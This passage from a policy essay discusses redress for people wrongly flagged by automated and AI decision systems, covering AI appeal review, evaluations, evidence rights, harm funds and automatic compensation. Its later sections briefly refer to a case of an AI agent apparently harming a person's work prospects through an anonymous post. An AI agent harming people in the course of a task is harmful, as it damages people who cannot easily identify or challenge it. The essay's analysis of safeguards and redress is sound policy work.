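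An organisation can make AI review safer by running it several times on the same case, each time changing details that should not matter, such as the claimant's name. If the answers differ, a person should decide the case. The organisation could also let the AI clear people but not reject their claims. The AI would clear some guilty people by mistake, so staff should check a random sample of the cases it clears.

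AI-written appeals could overload appeals offices and slow the correction of errors. Suppose an office can decide 10,000 cases a year and now receives 10,000 appeals, half of them justified. If AI help raises that to 40,000 appeals, 15,000 of them justified, and staff take them in random order, they will correct only about 3,750 errors in the first year, down from 5,000. Mass-produced credit disputes have already put credit bureaus under this kind of pressure. But banning AI-written appeals would shut out the 10,000 extra people with good cases. The office would do better to group appeals by cause, so that it can settle thousands of them with one finding about two-weekly pay.

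Tests of AI in this work are still a poor guide to how well it would handle real appeals:

- Nevada agreed in 2024 to use a Google AI system to read transcripts of unemployment benefit appeals and draft rulings for officials to check. The state hoped to cut hours of writing to minutes. It does not appear to have published a comparison of the drafts' accuracy with that of its officials. If officials have only a few minutes for each case, they may approve drafts without reading the evidence.
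- The legal scholars Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave the model GPT-4o a mock war crimes appeal in 2025. It followed precedent closely and ignored how sympathetic the defendant seemed, whereas human judges in an earlier experiment had responded to sympathy. Such consistency would help a claimant when officials have misapplied a good rule. It would do nothing for one harmed by a bad rule, such as Robodebt's averaging.
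- DoNotPay, an American company, sold what it called a "robot lawyer". The Federal Trade Commission ordered it to pay $193,000 in 2025, after alleging that it had never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer.

A better test would take old appeals whose correct results are known, hide the results, and compare how well AI reviewers, human reviewers, and the two together decide them. It should count both the wrongly accused people each method fails to clear and the guilty people it clears.

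### Rights to evidence, harm funds and automatic payments

Stewart proposes a right to evidence that would let people test a system before they sue, but it remains largely untried. It would suit a hiring or credit model that gives stable scores. If a model's answers vary, a person would have to repeat each test, so Stewart's limit of 50 queries might cover only five versions of their details, tested ten times each.

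Some faults also become visible only when many people's results are compared. In a case that Stewart describes, the US employment regulator won a $365,000 settlement from iTutorGroup after comparing results across applicants and finding that the company's software rejected those over 55. One applicant's tests might have revealed the age rule, but not how many others it had excluded. Evidence also cannot help where the law bars the claim. In all six of Stewart's cases against online platforms, the claimants had full access to evidence but lost because the platforms had legal immunity.

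Aisling McMahon, Alena Buyx and Barbara Prainsack have proposed harm mitigation bodies for people harmed by the use of data whom the law does not adequately help. These bodies would collect reports of harm, which could reveal patterns, and could give some people money. They might help someone in Shambaugh's position who had lost work but could not identify the operator. No country appears to have created one in this form. The UK's proposed permanent redress body is narrower, since it would deal with wrongs by public bodies.

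Britain's Motor Insurers' Bureau, which compensates people injured by hit-and-run drivers and is funded by a levy on motor insurers, is a working precedent. The designers of a similar fund for AI would need to decide who pays, because most people who run agents have no insurance. They would also need a way to tell genuine claims from false ones without an attacker to question. A police report usually helps to establish that a crash took place, but proving that an employer rejected someone because of an anonymous post is much harder.

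Automatic compensation has been tested more than the other two ideas, though for much simpler harms. Since 2019, many of Britain's large broadband companies have credited customers for slow repairs and missed appointments without waiting for a claim, under a voluntary scheme set up by the regulator Ofcom. A benefit agency could likewise pay $50 for each week between first taking someone's money and cancelling the finding. Ruth would get about $2,400 if the agency had first taken money soon after its decision. She could still claim the rest of her losses.

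Having to pay for every error it admitted would give the agency a reason not to admit them. It could keep insisting that someone committed fraud, whereas a broadband company cannot easily deny that an engineer failed to arrive. One way to avoid this is to charge the agency for its estimated errors, whether or not it admits them. If independent auditors sampled its files and estimated 50,000 false flags, and the agency had compensated 30,000 people, it would pay the compensation for the other 20,000 into a fund for finding them. Correcting another case would then cost the agency nothing extra.

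### Whether to prepare for harms nobody has seen

One objection to this preparation is that money spent on hypothetical victims can't go to the carers and postmasters who are still waiting for redress. Planners also predict badly, as the Post Office did when it estimated how many people would claim. Most applicants to a fund designed for attacks by AI agents might have a different problem. There is also little evidence about how often agents harm people on their own, and even Shambaugh's case may have involved more human direction than the operator admitted.

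Prevention may be a better use of the money too. Cutting the error rate from 0.5% to 0.25% would spare 25,000 people in the earlier example, and most would surely prefer that to compensation. Small organisations would also struggle more than large ones with the fixed costs of new safeguards, and might keep using older systems that make more mistakes.

These are good reasons to delay expensive new institutions and to start any harm fund as a small pilot. They are weaker reasons to delay logs, recipient lists and pauses before severe steps, because these measures help whether the error comes from an AI agent, a spreadsheet or a clerk. Some of them also have to be in place before the error occurs, since an agency that never kept a list of recipients cannot recover one later, though it can still set up a compensation fund a year after a scandal breaks.
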